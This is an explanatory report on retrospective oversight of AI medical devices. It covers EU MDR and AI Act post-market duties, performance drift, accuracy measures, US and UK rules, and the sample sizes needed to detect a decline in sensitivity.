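# Retrospective oversight of AI medical devices: continuous monitoring and post-market clinical follow-up

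## Retrospective oversight and the terms needed to discuss it

In retrospective oversight of an AI medical device, people review the device's past performance, for one patient over time or for a group of patients, and adjust, restrict or withdraw it if it has performed badly. An AI medical device is any medical device that is or contains an AI system, such as software that reads scans for signs of cancer or a controller that doses insulin. In real-time oversight, which is more familiar, a clinician or patient checks the device's output, or can override or stop the device, before or while the output takes effect. This suits devices that give advice at a pace people can follow, but some devices act too quickly or too often for that, and some failures cannot be detected from any single output.

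In May 2021, COCIR, the European association of imaging, electromedical and health-IT manufacturers, argued for retrospective oversight in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation*, using the example of an AI-based robot for eye surgery. It argued that where an action needs great speed or accuracy to be safe, direct human control may add risk, because the surgeon decides too slowly and cannot fully sense what the instrument is doing. The most effective human supervision would then be continuous oversight together with periodic review of the robot's past performance, for single patients or for cohorts (defined groups of patients). COCIR suggested that this review could form part of post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF), the duty in EU law to keep collecting clinical data on a device already on sale.

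The physical premise is sound. *Artificial intelligence, robotics and eye surgery* (Urias, Patel and colleagues, 2019), which COCIR cites here, places retinal microsurgery close to the human limits of steadiness, accuracy and sensitivity to small forces. *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* (2025) reports that surgeons sometimes have to peel a membrane 2.5 μm thick from the retina, while the average hand tremor is about 100 μm, forty times as much. It also reports that the forces involved are usually below 7.5 millinewtons, less than the weight of one gram.

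The robot was largely hypothetical, though. *Robot-Assisted Eye Surgery* (2024), a systematic review, describes stabilised hand-held instruments and robotic arms that a surgeon steers from a console, and it reports limited adoption even of these. Robots that combine imaging guidance with AI-based control are now emerging, according to *The Impact of Vitreoretinal Surgery in Patients with Uveitis* (2026). However, *Next‐Generation Surgery* (2026) states that AI-assisted surgical robots in general still cannot operate without a surgeon, because each patient's anatomy differs and often calls for judgement during surgery. COCIR offered no data to show that periodic review would catch a bad robot. COCIR also represents manufacturers, and the same paper concludes that the EU needs no new rules for AI in healthcare. These points do not refute the argument, but the claim "most effective" needs evidence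 from another source.

### When a person can step in

COCIR lists three conditions for real-time control. The person needs situational awareness (a good enough grasp of what the device and the patient are doing), enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link or a physical control.

Ordinary devices can fail each of them. A breathing machine for sleep apnoea adjusts its air pressure all night while its user is asleep. The eye-surgery robot could finish a movement before a signal travelled from the surgeon's eye to the brain and on to the hand. COCIR says the manufacturer of software that reads PCR tests (laboratory tests that detect genetic material) had to disable the molecular biologist's means of intervening, because the software was more precise and reliable alone than with the biologist. COCIR attributes this requirement to the US Food and Drug Administration,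 but its only source is a personal communication.

A condition can also be met at first but not later. COCIR gives the example of a self-driving car that still needs an attentive driver. The car may cover 100,000 km before an accident, and by then the driver may trust it too much to be watching. COCIR also acknowledges that automation can erode the skill needed to take over, and that a device trained on few cases of a rare disease may need a human in the loop to perform at its best.

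The three conditions come almost word for word from a 2019 report on weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* sets them out for people who supervise autonomous systems and warns of the same human weaknesses, including automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily). The ICRC and COCIR draw nearly opposite conclusions. The ICRC considers the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate an absolute minimum for an autonomous weapon, and says people should tolerate less autonomy the more complex a task is. When a person cannot meet the conditions, COCIR would take the person out of the loop and supervise afterwards.

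The dispute is over whether to keep a device out of use when real-time control fails, or to use it and monitor its record. COCIR's answer, to use it, has some support in medicine that it lacks in warfare. The alternative to the device may be a person whose hand trembles, and a device that repeats one task on thousands of similar patients produces a record that people can study. But a later review cannot undo an injury, so retrospective oversight protects only later patients, or the same patient later on. A device that relies on it alone must therefore be safe enough before it is first used.

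### Who looks, at what, and when

Several activities go under the name of oversight, and they differ in what they can put right.

| Activity | Who looks | At what | When | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time oversight | The clinician or patient using the device | One output or action | Before or while it takes effect | That output, or whether the device keeps running |
| Continuous monitoring | Software, and the staff who answer its alerts | The flow of inputs, outputs and results | All the time | Nothing directly; an alert leads people to investigate |
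| Per-patient review | Usually the treating clinician | One patient's history with the device | At intervals | That patient's settings, or whether the patient stays on the device |
| Cohort review | Analysts and clinicians at the hospital or manufacturer | Results across a defined group of patients | At intervals, or after an alert | The decision threshold, the software version, the groups on which the hospital uses the device |
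| Post-market surveillance (PMS) | The manufacturer | All experience with the device after sale, including complaints and incidents | Throughout the device's life | The design, the instructions, whether the device stays on sale |
| PMCF | The manufacturer, with clinicians who supply data | Clinical data that it deliberately sets out to collect | To a plan, throughout the device's life | The clinical evidence for the device, and through it the claims, the instructions or the design |

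The rows overlap. PMS and PMCF are legal duties of the manufacturer, and PMCF is part of PMS. A manufacturer can use monitoring and both kinds of review to fulfil these duties. Hospitals can also run their own reviews.

Whether per-patient review is possible depends on the device. COCIR mentions software that calculates drug doses for a person with Parkinson's disease and keeps adapting as the illness progresses. After some months, a neurologist can use the patient's record of doses, tremor and side effects to judge whether the software is working well for that patient. COCIR's other example, an algorithm that screens travellers for tuberculosis at airports, may screen each person only once. Without a personal history to review, reviewers can judge how well the algorithm works only from a cohort.

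Continuous monitoring covers more than accuracy. In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) list checks on whether the input data are complete and consistent, on the outputs, on response time, and on the computers that run the device, with dashboards and automatic alerts for anything unusual. They add structured reports from clinicians, who they believe notice subtle or local failures that automated checks miss. The paper is a commentary by two authors from cardiology departments and two from an engineering department, and it has no data of its own, but it points to a drawback that COCIR leaves out. A hospital that removes the clinician from each decision loses some of the reports that its later reviews would have used.

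### Accuracy in a group of 1,000 patients

Reviewers need measures of how often a device is right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease the device is meant to detect.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flags the patient | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Device clears the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the device flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, 855 of 900, or 95%. Both are calculated from patients' true disease status, but a clinician starts with the device's result and needs the predictive values to judge how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 90 of 135, or 67%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients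 who do not have it, 855 of 865, or 99%.

Many devices give a probability rather than a yes or no. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match actual outcomes. If the device in the table assigned each flagged patient a 67% risk, its calibration in that group would be good, because 67% of them are ill. If it assigned them 90%, it would overestimate their risk, although its sensitivity and specificity would be the same. Where the device turns probabilities into decisions, someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so a user who moves it alters the device's sensitivity and specificity without changing the algorithm.

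Every figure in the table depends on knowing which column each patient belongs in. The reference standard determines this. It is the best available answer against which to judge the device's output, such as a biopsy, the agreed opinion of several experts or a later diagnosis. In daily practice, the reference standard is often missing. Doctors seldom take a biopsy from a patient the device has cleared, so the 10 missed cases may come to light years later or never. A hospital can then count its false alarms fairly soon but still not know the device's sensitivity.

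### How performance drifts

A device can achieve these figures when it goes on sale and later fall short of them without any change to its software. In guidance for adopters in the UK health service, the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives this as a reason to monitor devices, since changes around a device can take its performance outside the criteria it was previously validated against. Such change is called drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA and distinguishes three forms of drift. In the definitions that follow, X stands for the inputs the device receives and y for the outcome it tries to predict, and the comparison is between an earlier batch of patients and a later one.

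Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Rotalinti and colleagues cite de Vries and colleagues' evaluation of an AI system for breast screening. A software update to the mammography machine subtly altered the images, and the rate at which the system recalled women for further tests tripled, although nobody had changed the AI. Even if a device still ranks patients correctly, covariate drift can greatly raise or lower the number who cross a treatment threshold.

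Target drift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(y). The COVID-19 pandemic sharply raised the rate of pneumonia, and vaccination later reduced the prevalence of COVID-19 itself. Suppose that the disease in the table becomes rarer, so that 20 patients in 1,000 have it instead of 100, while sick and healthy patients look the same to the device as before. Sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%, but the device now flags 18 sick patients and 49 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value falls from 67% to 27%. A reviewer who tracked only sensitivity and specificity would miss the change, while clinicians would find that nearly three in four alarms were false. The stated risk of 67% would also be far too high.

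Concept drift is a change in the link between inputs and outcome, P(y|X), so that the same inputs no longer imply the same probability of the outcome. When medical bodies revise the level of HbA1c (a blood measure of long-term sugar) at which doctors diagnose diabetes, a patient whose blood has not changed can move from healthy to ill, and a device trained on the old definition will misclassify that patient. Vaccination similarly affected models that predict death from COVID-19, because infection carried a different risk in vaccinated people. It makes more sense to treat a new decision threshold as a change to the device, because it does not alter the link between findings and disease, although Rotalinti and colleagues count it as concept drift.

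The three forms do not come apart cleanly. The overall rate of a disease is the sum, over every kind of patient, of how common that kind is and how often it has the disease:

P(y) = Σ P(y|X) P(X)

The left side can change only if something on the right changes, so target drift always occurs with at least one of the other two. The device itself may cause the change. A sepsis alarm that prompts early treatment simultaneously alters the patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order and the relation between early signs and outcome. A fall in performance is therefore not enough to identify its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first establishing whether performance has worsened, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and then checking whether the labels or diagnostic definitions have changed. They propose this as a way to rank likely causes, and they regard measuring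 how much each of several simultaneous drifts contributed as an unsolved problem.

### Expected error and fault

All diagnostic devices make some errors, so reviewers need to distinguish ordinary errors from faults. COCIR uses the device's specification to do this. A false positive or false negative is not a fault if it falls within the sensitivity and specificity expected of the device given the state of the art. A device that has drifted out of specification, for instance because the hospital managed its data badly, does have a fault. EU rules then require means to reduce the consequences as far as possible, and COCIR gives the examples of returning the algorithm to an earlier state or resetting part of it.

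What counts as a fault therefore depends heavily on the specification. If two manufacturers sold the same software and it missed the same cancers, the one that promised 80% sensitivity would have fewer faults to answer for than the one that promised 90%. The reference to the state of the art limits this, because a device must also match generally accepted good practice. That standard rises, so a device can fall short without drifting if other methods become better. A device can also meet its specification on average but fail one group of patients badly because, as COCIR notes in discussing bias, a difference may appear only within a sub-population.

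COCIR takes the word "fault" from the safety rules for electrical equipment, where it covers events such as a tube coming loose from a ventilator. Anyone who sees the loose tube has seen the fault. Drift differs in that it is a change in a rate, and a single case has no rate. In the 1,000-patient table the device misses 10 of every 100 sick patients when it works exactly as specified. Suppose that drift would double that to 20. One missed patient is then twice as likely if the device has drifted as if it has not, which is weak evidence. A doctor who had thought the chance of drift was 5% should now put it at

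(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. The miss may have done grave harm, and it deserves an investigation for the patient's sake, but by itself it leaves the device more likely sound than not. To tell the two apart a reviewer has to count errors over many patients, and how many is a matter of sample size.

A single error can be enough to show a fault if the specification limits every output and not just the error rate. For example, a dosing controller that exceeds its fixed maximum dose once is faulty. A single error can also be enough if engineers can trace it to a definite cause, such as an input from the wrong patient's file. Most wrong readings of a scan are inconclusive on their own, because they look the same whether the image was hard to read or the device has changed.

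## What the law requires once a device is in use

Two EU laws govern an AI medical device after it goes on sale. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 covers every medical device and places nearly all its duties on the manufacturer. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties specific to AI, including some for the hospital. Its main requirements for medical devices do not start until August 2028, so as of December 2026 the duties in force come almost entirely from the MDR.

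*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies both laws to one example, software that reads prostate MRI scans. When the software rules out clinically significant cancer with confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist looks at the scan. Less certain negatives and likely cancers go to a radiologist. The team of AI specialists, radiologists and lawyers modelled the software on a system from an international benchmarking challenge. They collected no clinical data, so the paper can show what the duties are but not how well they work.

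### Surveillance and reporting under the MDR

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The prostate software is in class III. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. It must certify any device in class IIa or above before sale and audit the manufacturer afterwards.

Article 83 requires every manufacturer to run a PMS system, proportionate to the device's risk, for as long as the device is in use. The system must actively gather data on quality, performance and safety rather than wait for complaints. The manufacturer must use the data to update its assessment of benefits and risks, its instructions and its clinical evaluation, and to decide whether the device needs correcting. For the prostate software, Shojaei and colleagues propose that hospitals record each time a user confirms or overrides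 an output, flags an unusual case or corrects the heatmap that marks a suspected lesion. If a cleared man later goes to a radiologist because of new clinical information, the record should include the original output, the decision to escalate and the reason for it.

Article 84 requires a written PMS plan, and Annex III lists its contents. The plan's data sources include incident reports, user feedback, scientific literature, registers and public information about similar devices. The plan must also set out how the manufacturer will investigate complaints, trace affected devices and start corrective action, and include either a PMCF plan or a reason for not having one.

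Annex III also requires "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing benefits and risks. An indicator for the prostate software might be the share of cleared men in whom doctors find significant cancer within two years. The threshold would be the share above which the manufacturer must reconsider whether the device is safe enough. The MDR lets the manufacturer choose both, so a complete plan could set the threshold too high for any realistic decline in performance to reach, unless the notified body objects.

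Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report at least yearly for devices in classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa. The report summarises the surveillance data, the main PMCF findings and any corrective action. It also gives sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device and who they are, which reviewers need to turn a count of errors into a rate. The notified body evaluates each report for class III devices. Shojaei and colleagues propose adding hospital data, such as the proportion of scans the software cleared and the results of random checks.

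Article 87 covers serious incidents, in which a device led or might have led to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer must report an incident as soon as it establishes, or reasonably suspects, that the device was a cause. It has at most 15 days in general, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an event qualifies must still report it, and may send an incomplete report first.

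These rules are easier to apply to a broken part than to a known error rate. Shojaei and colleagues treat any missed or delayed diagnosis of significant prostate cancer as an incident, and a cluster of them as a suspected serious incident, but COCIR does not regard an error within the device's expected sensitivity as a fault. The MDR offers some support for both views. It defines an incident broadly, to include any deterioration in performance, but a device specified to miss 10% of cancers has not deteriorated if it misses 10%. Article 87 also exempts expected side-effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified, although it is doubtful whether a missed cancer is a side-effect.

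If single misses do not qualify, the most important duty is trend reporting under Article 88. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly alter the balance of benefit and risk and may create unacceptable risks. The manufacturer compares the observed rate with the rate foreseen in its technical documentation, using the method and observation period set in its PMS plan. Shojaei and colleagues give the example of a device that still classifies scans correctly while its heatmaps drift away from the lesions. A rising number of such cases could justify a report even though no single case would.

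Trend reporting is the closest the MDR comes to requiring cohort review. Its weakness is that hospitals do not submit trend reports, and the manufacturer can count only the errors that someone recognises and passes on. This excludes missed cancers that have not yet been discovered.

If an investigation confirms a problem, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall the device and tell users through a field safety notice. In one example from Shojaei and colleagues, the software misses more cancers on scans made with a particular scanner setting. The hospital sends all those scans to radiologists until the manufacturer has fixed the software, but can still use automatic clearance for other scans.

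### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, which covers MDR classes IIa to III and a few class I devices. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption do not meet this test, according to MDCG (2025), a set of answers from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of member-state representatives. A hospital that builds its own prostate software could therefore fall outside the duties described here.

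Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the manufacturer and the hospital. Shojaei and colleagues list the data to log for the prostate software: the decision, the confidence score, the software version, the scanner settings, the time and any override. A reviewer could use these records to reconstruct how the software came to clear a particular man.

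The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for cancer screening or triage. If a missed cancer is discovered two years later, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months can no longer tell which version or setting produced the error.

Article 26 gives hospitals duties of their own. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. They must also monitor the device, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend its use.

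Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. These duties overlap heavily with PMS under the MDR, and the manufacturer may combine the two. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary by a compliance-software company, lists logs, hospital feedback and interactions with other AI systems among what existing surveillance must expand to cover. Interactions could matter for the prostate software if, for instance, another AI system sharpened the images before they reached it.

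The AI Act sets its own deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but for medical devices Article 73(10) limits this reporting to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reports of injury fall under the MDR. Unlawful discrimination against a group of patients could still require a report under the AI Act.

### Ten groups of duties in two laws

Shojaei and colleagues sorted the duties into ten groups and judged which law contributed more to each.

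| Group of duties | Example for the prostate software | Which law contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| Planning post-market oversight | Staff record overrides and escalations under a written plan | Both about equally |
| Trend reports on non-serious incidents | The manufacturer reports a significant rise in misplaced heatmaps | MDR only |
| Serious-incident reports | The hospital passes on a cluster of missed cancers | MDR, slightly |
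| Investigation after an incident | Radiologists preserve scans and outputs and avoid local fixes | Both about equally |
| Corrective action and safety notices | The hospital suspends automatic clearance for one scanner setting | MDR, slightly |
| Risks found without an incident report | The manufacturer follows up complaints or odd patterns in the logs | MDR, slightly |
| Readiness for inspection by authorities | The manufacturer supplies safety reports, data and, where justified, source code | MDR, slightly |
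| Documentation and logs | The software records each decision, its confidence and the version | AI Act, slightly |
| Human oversight | Trained staff can override a decision and send the scan to a radiologist | AI Act, strongly |
| Safe and transparent technology | Staff divert scans with missing or corrupted images | AI Act, strongly |

The laws differ most on trend reporting and human oversight. The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 88 of the MDR, which covers trend reporting. The MDR does not specifically require human oversight, although its general safety rules for software could imply a means of override. A manufacturer could comply with the MDR by tracking error rates for a device that no clinician supervises, but the AI Act would also require a way for people to oversee it.

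Under both laws, much of the evidence comes from hospital staff. Shojaei and colleagues warn that the extra work of collecting it could disrupt care and raise concerns about liability. They suggest adding three short entries to the systems radiologists already use: the AI output, whether anyone overrode it, and why. This would make it easier to review scans that someone opens, but when the software clears a scan alone, there is no override to record, so hospitals need another source of evidence.

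### Can later review count as human oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If this means that a person must be able to check every output before it takes effect, the prostate software could not clear scans alone and COCIR's eye-surgery robot could not work at full speed. The argument that retrospective review can satisfy the article has four premises:

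1. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to fit the device's risks, autonomy and context of use, so different devices may need different forms of oversight.
2. Article 14(2) gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risk, and a person who intervenes too slowly or less accurately than the device can increase it.
3. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, but only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a manufacturer may omit an ability that would endanger the patient.
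4. The list includes monitoring the system for anomalies and unexpected performance, and people can detect a change in an error rate only by looking back over many outputs.

If all four hold, retrospective review is a lawful form of oversight wherever real-time control is impossible or harmful.

The claim that oversight should fit the device is well founded, and MDCG repeats it, but it may give the conclusion little support. Someone who thinks real-time oversight is compulsory can agree that its strength should vary with the device and still hold that every device must have some.

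MDCG also supports the claim that human intervention can add risk. It states that a highly autonomous surgical device should be designed not to allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk. This is close to COCIR's example. In the same passage, however, a healthcare professional oversees the operation and can override the device to varying degrees. The guidance would let a manufacturer lock out the surgeon during a dangerous movement, but it does not suggest replacing the surgeon's oversight with a review of past operations.

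The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" is harder to rely on for the rest of Article 14(4), which lists abilities such as disregarding, overriding or reversing an output "in any particular situation" and bringing the system to a safe halt. Much depends on whether a later reviewer can still undo the output. A hospital can call back a man whose scan the software wrongly cleared, possibly in time to treat him, but it cannot reverse a cut in the retina. The argument for retrospective review is therefore stronger for the prostate software than for the robot COCIR used to introduce it.

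The claim about monitoring is correct but incomplete. Articles 26 and 72 of the Act already provide for such monitoring, so opponents can argue that Article 14 must require something more. That argument has some merit, but the articles have different functions. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect data, whereas Article 14 requires it to build a device that others can oversee. The same review might draw on both.

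Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", which can be read in two ways. The narrow reading covers only the time when the device is processing a scan or making an incision. The broad reading covers the months or years for which the hospital uses the device, which would include a monthly review. The power to act in a particular situation favours the narrow reading. MDCG lends some support to the broad reading by describing design choices that let people oversee a system's functioning and address its effects over its life cycle.

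Shojaei and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the term "human oversight", which could mean verifying outputs, such as confirming a lesion, or ensuring that the system works properly, for example by storing and reviewing logs. They prefer a combination of the two for the prostate software. Users must be able to override a decision and send a scan to a radiologist. Radiologists would check a fixed proportion of cleared scans, chosen at random, rather than read them all, and would discuss discrepancies. Urologists and pathologists would report cancers that the software missed.

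This mixture fits the text better than retrospective review alone. Article 14 concerns design, so a manufacturer can include a stop control and a means of override even if staff seldom use them and rely mainly on periodic review. A device that nobody can stop or disregard would be hard to reconcile with the article, however thorough the later review.

The oversight must also be effective, and random checks can fall short. Suppose the software misses cancer in 1 of every 100 men it clears, and radiologists re-read a random 5% of 1,000 cleared scans. Even if they recognise every cancer in those 50 scans, they would find, on average, only one missed cancer in every two such rounds. Neither law specifies a sample size.

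The legal question remains open. MDCG guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. The European Commission has yet to issue the required guidelines on Article 14, and the technical standards that would turn the article into testable requirements are late. Shojaei and colleagues call for guidance on minimum oversight actions and on the thresholds at which staff should escalate a case.

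### The 2026 amendment to the AI Act

The AI Act originally set August 2027 as the start of its high-risk rules for medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. The new date applies to the sections containing Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 72, which contains the monitoring duty, is in another chapter, and the amendment does not explicitly postpone it. But Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies medical devices as high-risk also starts in August 2028, so the monitoring duty appears to have no practical effect on these devices before then.

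Devices already on sale at that date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council base the exemption on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so a manufacturer could still sell new units of an unchanged device under it years later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this may include devices for some public hospitals.

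The exemption is awkward for retrospective oversight, because the performance of an unchanged algorithm can still drift. The AI Act's logging and monitoring duties will not apply to many such devices, and a manufacturer can postpone those duties by putting off a redesign. The MDR's duties apply throughout.

Industry groups had asked for a single route to compliance through the device laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most of its rules do not apply directly, but the final compromise kept them under both the AI Act and the device laws. Machinery was moved to that part. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the device industry's lobby MedTech Europe, proposes keeping the requirements for human oversight and logging and having notified bodies check them as part of their ordinary MDR assessment.

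The amendment keeps devices under the AI Act but lets the Commission reduce overlaps with the MDR. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block) specifying where a duty may be limited. A duty may be limited only where the MDR already gives equivalent or higher protection, and overall protection must not fall. The Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include logging and human oversight, but not the hospital duties in Article 26 or the monitoring duty in Article 72.

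In principle, the Commission could therefore limit Article 14 for medical devices. It would first have to show that the MDR protects patients equally well on that point, which would be difficult if Shojaei and colleagues are right that the MDR has no specific duty of human oversight. Logging poses a similar but smaller problem, because the MDR does require extensive documentation.

The amendment also dropped the binding template for monitoring plans under Article 72, which the Commission should have adopted by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council say the change lets manufacturers tailor monitoring to their organisation. The change also makes plans harder to compare, since two manufacturers of similar software may track different measures.

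### The proposal to revise the MDR

The MDR may change before the AI Act's duties begin. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision that aims to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current rules (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry, according to the proposal (European Commission, 2025).

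Several changes would reduce the information available to outside reviewers. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years after the first year, instead of annually. The deadline for some serious-incident reports would increase from 15 to 30 days, and notified bodies would carry out surveillance audits only every two years. Manufacturers would still have to monitor their devices continuously, but a notified body might learn of a gradual decline in a device's performance a year later than it does now.

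The proposal would also reopen the question the 2026 amendment had settled. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Article 14 of the AI Act might then no longer apply directly to these devices, and the outcome of the dispute over retrospective review would depend on the wording that replaced it.

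Parliament has been working on its own version. Its rapporteur, the member who leads work on the file, published a draft with more than 130 amendments in July 2026. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* says the draft simplifies some rules further but restores other duties on manufacturers. The public health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, which draws on the committee's press release, the committee supports removing requirements that the AI Act and the MDR duplicate, and wants the Commission to propose tailored rules for AI devices through delegated acts. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

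The committee has thus treated human oversight as more than duplication. Its position is not yet Parliament's negotiating mandate. The full Parliament was due to vote in the session of 14–17 December, and negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states, can begin only after that. The current MDR remains in force until a revision becomes law.

### Great Britain

Great Britain's PMS regulations took effect on 16 June 2025 and resemble the MDR in outline. Manufacturers must have a surveillance system and plan, prepare periodic reports, look for trends and report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious public health threats. The rules cover devices that enter the British market with either an EU or a UK mark. Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act or its Article 14, so these duties apply to AI devices as they do to any other device.

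### The United States

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through FDA clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The main duties after clearance concern known harms. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

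Cleared devices have no general equivalent of the EU's periodic safety report or PMCF, but the FDA can impose similar work case by case. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it order surveillance of a class II or III device if, for example, failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. These orders normally last no more than three years. The FDA can also require studies as a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices and attach special controls to new types of moderate-risk device. In the EU, by contrast, every manufacturer must collect data unless it can justify doing less.

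If monitoring shows that a device has drifted, the manufacturer may want to retrain it, but a significant change ordinarily requires a new FDA application. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the manufacturer submits with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application, provided it follows the plan.

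For the prostate software, a PCCP might allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on images from a new scanner only if it keeps at least 90% sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans. The FDA may also require the manufacturer to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan. However, a PCCP does not oblige the manufacturer to retrain a device whose performance has drifted, and because the plan is written before sale, it may not cover the problems that arise later.

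The AI Act has a related rule for systems that continue to learn. OpenRegulatory explains that changes do not count as substantial modifications, and need no new assessment under that Act, if the manufacturer specified them in its original documentation and the first assessment covered them. The manufacturer must still check separately whether the MDR requires a new assessment. MDCG expects future EU guidance to draw on international work on PCCPs.

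In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked about performance measures, data sources, the signals that should trigger a response and how clinicians interact with the device. The request created no new duties. In August 2026 an FDA discussion paper on generative devices, which use AI to compose new text or images, raised the idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards.

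The exchange is attractive for these devices because a generative system can produce far more different outputs than anyone can test in advance. It also moves some of the risk to the first patients. Whether it is fair depends on how quickly monitoring would reveal a problem and whether the FDA could then restrict the device. A manufacturer that gets earlier market access in return for a study has less reason to finish it once sales have begun.

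Industry has replied to the FDA that existing controls are sufficient. These controls work reasonably well once someone has connected an injury to a device, but less well against a slow rise in missed diagnoses, because no single case reveals it.

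## Statistical theory: what a cohort can show and a single case cannot

A slow rise in missed diagnoses can be detected only by counting them, and statistical theory can give the number of patients the count must cover. Suppose a hospital uses a device on 10,000 patients a year, 1% of whom have the disease. The device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, while its specificity stays at 90%.

| Patients per year | Before the fall | After the fall |
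|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Diseased, cleared (misses) | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Healthy, cleared | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| All flagged | 1,080 | 1,070 |

The device misses twice as many patients as before but flags only 10 fewer a year. Chance alone typically changes the number flagged by about 31 a year.

A clinician who sees 1,000 of these patients a year meets about 10 with the disease. The device misses about one of them before its sensitivity falls and about two afterwards. Even so, the clinician has a 26% chance of seeing two or more misses in a year before the fall, and a 38% chance of seeing one or none in a year after it. If a doctor puts the chance of drift at 5%, as in the earlier case, two misses among 10 diseased patients should raise that estimate only to about 8%. Twenty misses among the hospital's 100 diseased patients should raise it to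 about 82%. The miss rate is the same in both records, and the hospital's is stronger evidence only because it covers ten times as many diseased patients.

### How many patients a test needs

A reviewer who wants a fixed rule has to choose two error rates. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the device is sound, the test wrongly reports a decline 5% of the time, and if sensitivity really has fallen to 80%, the test reports it 80% of the time. The normal approximation gives the number of diseased patients required:

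n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

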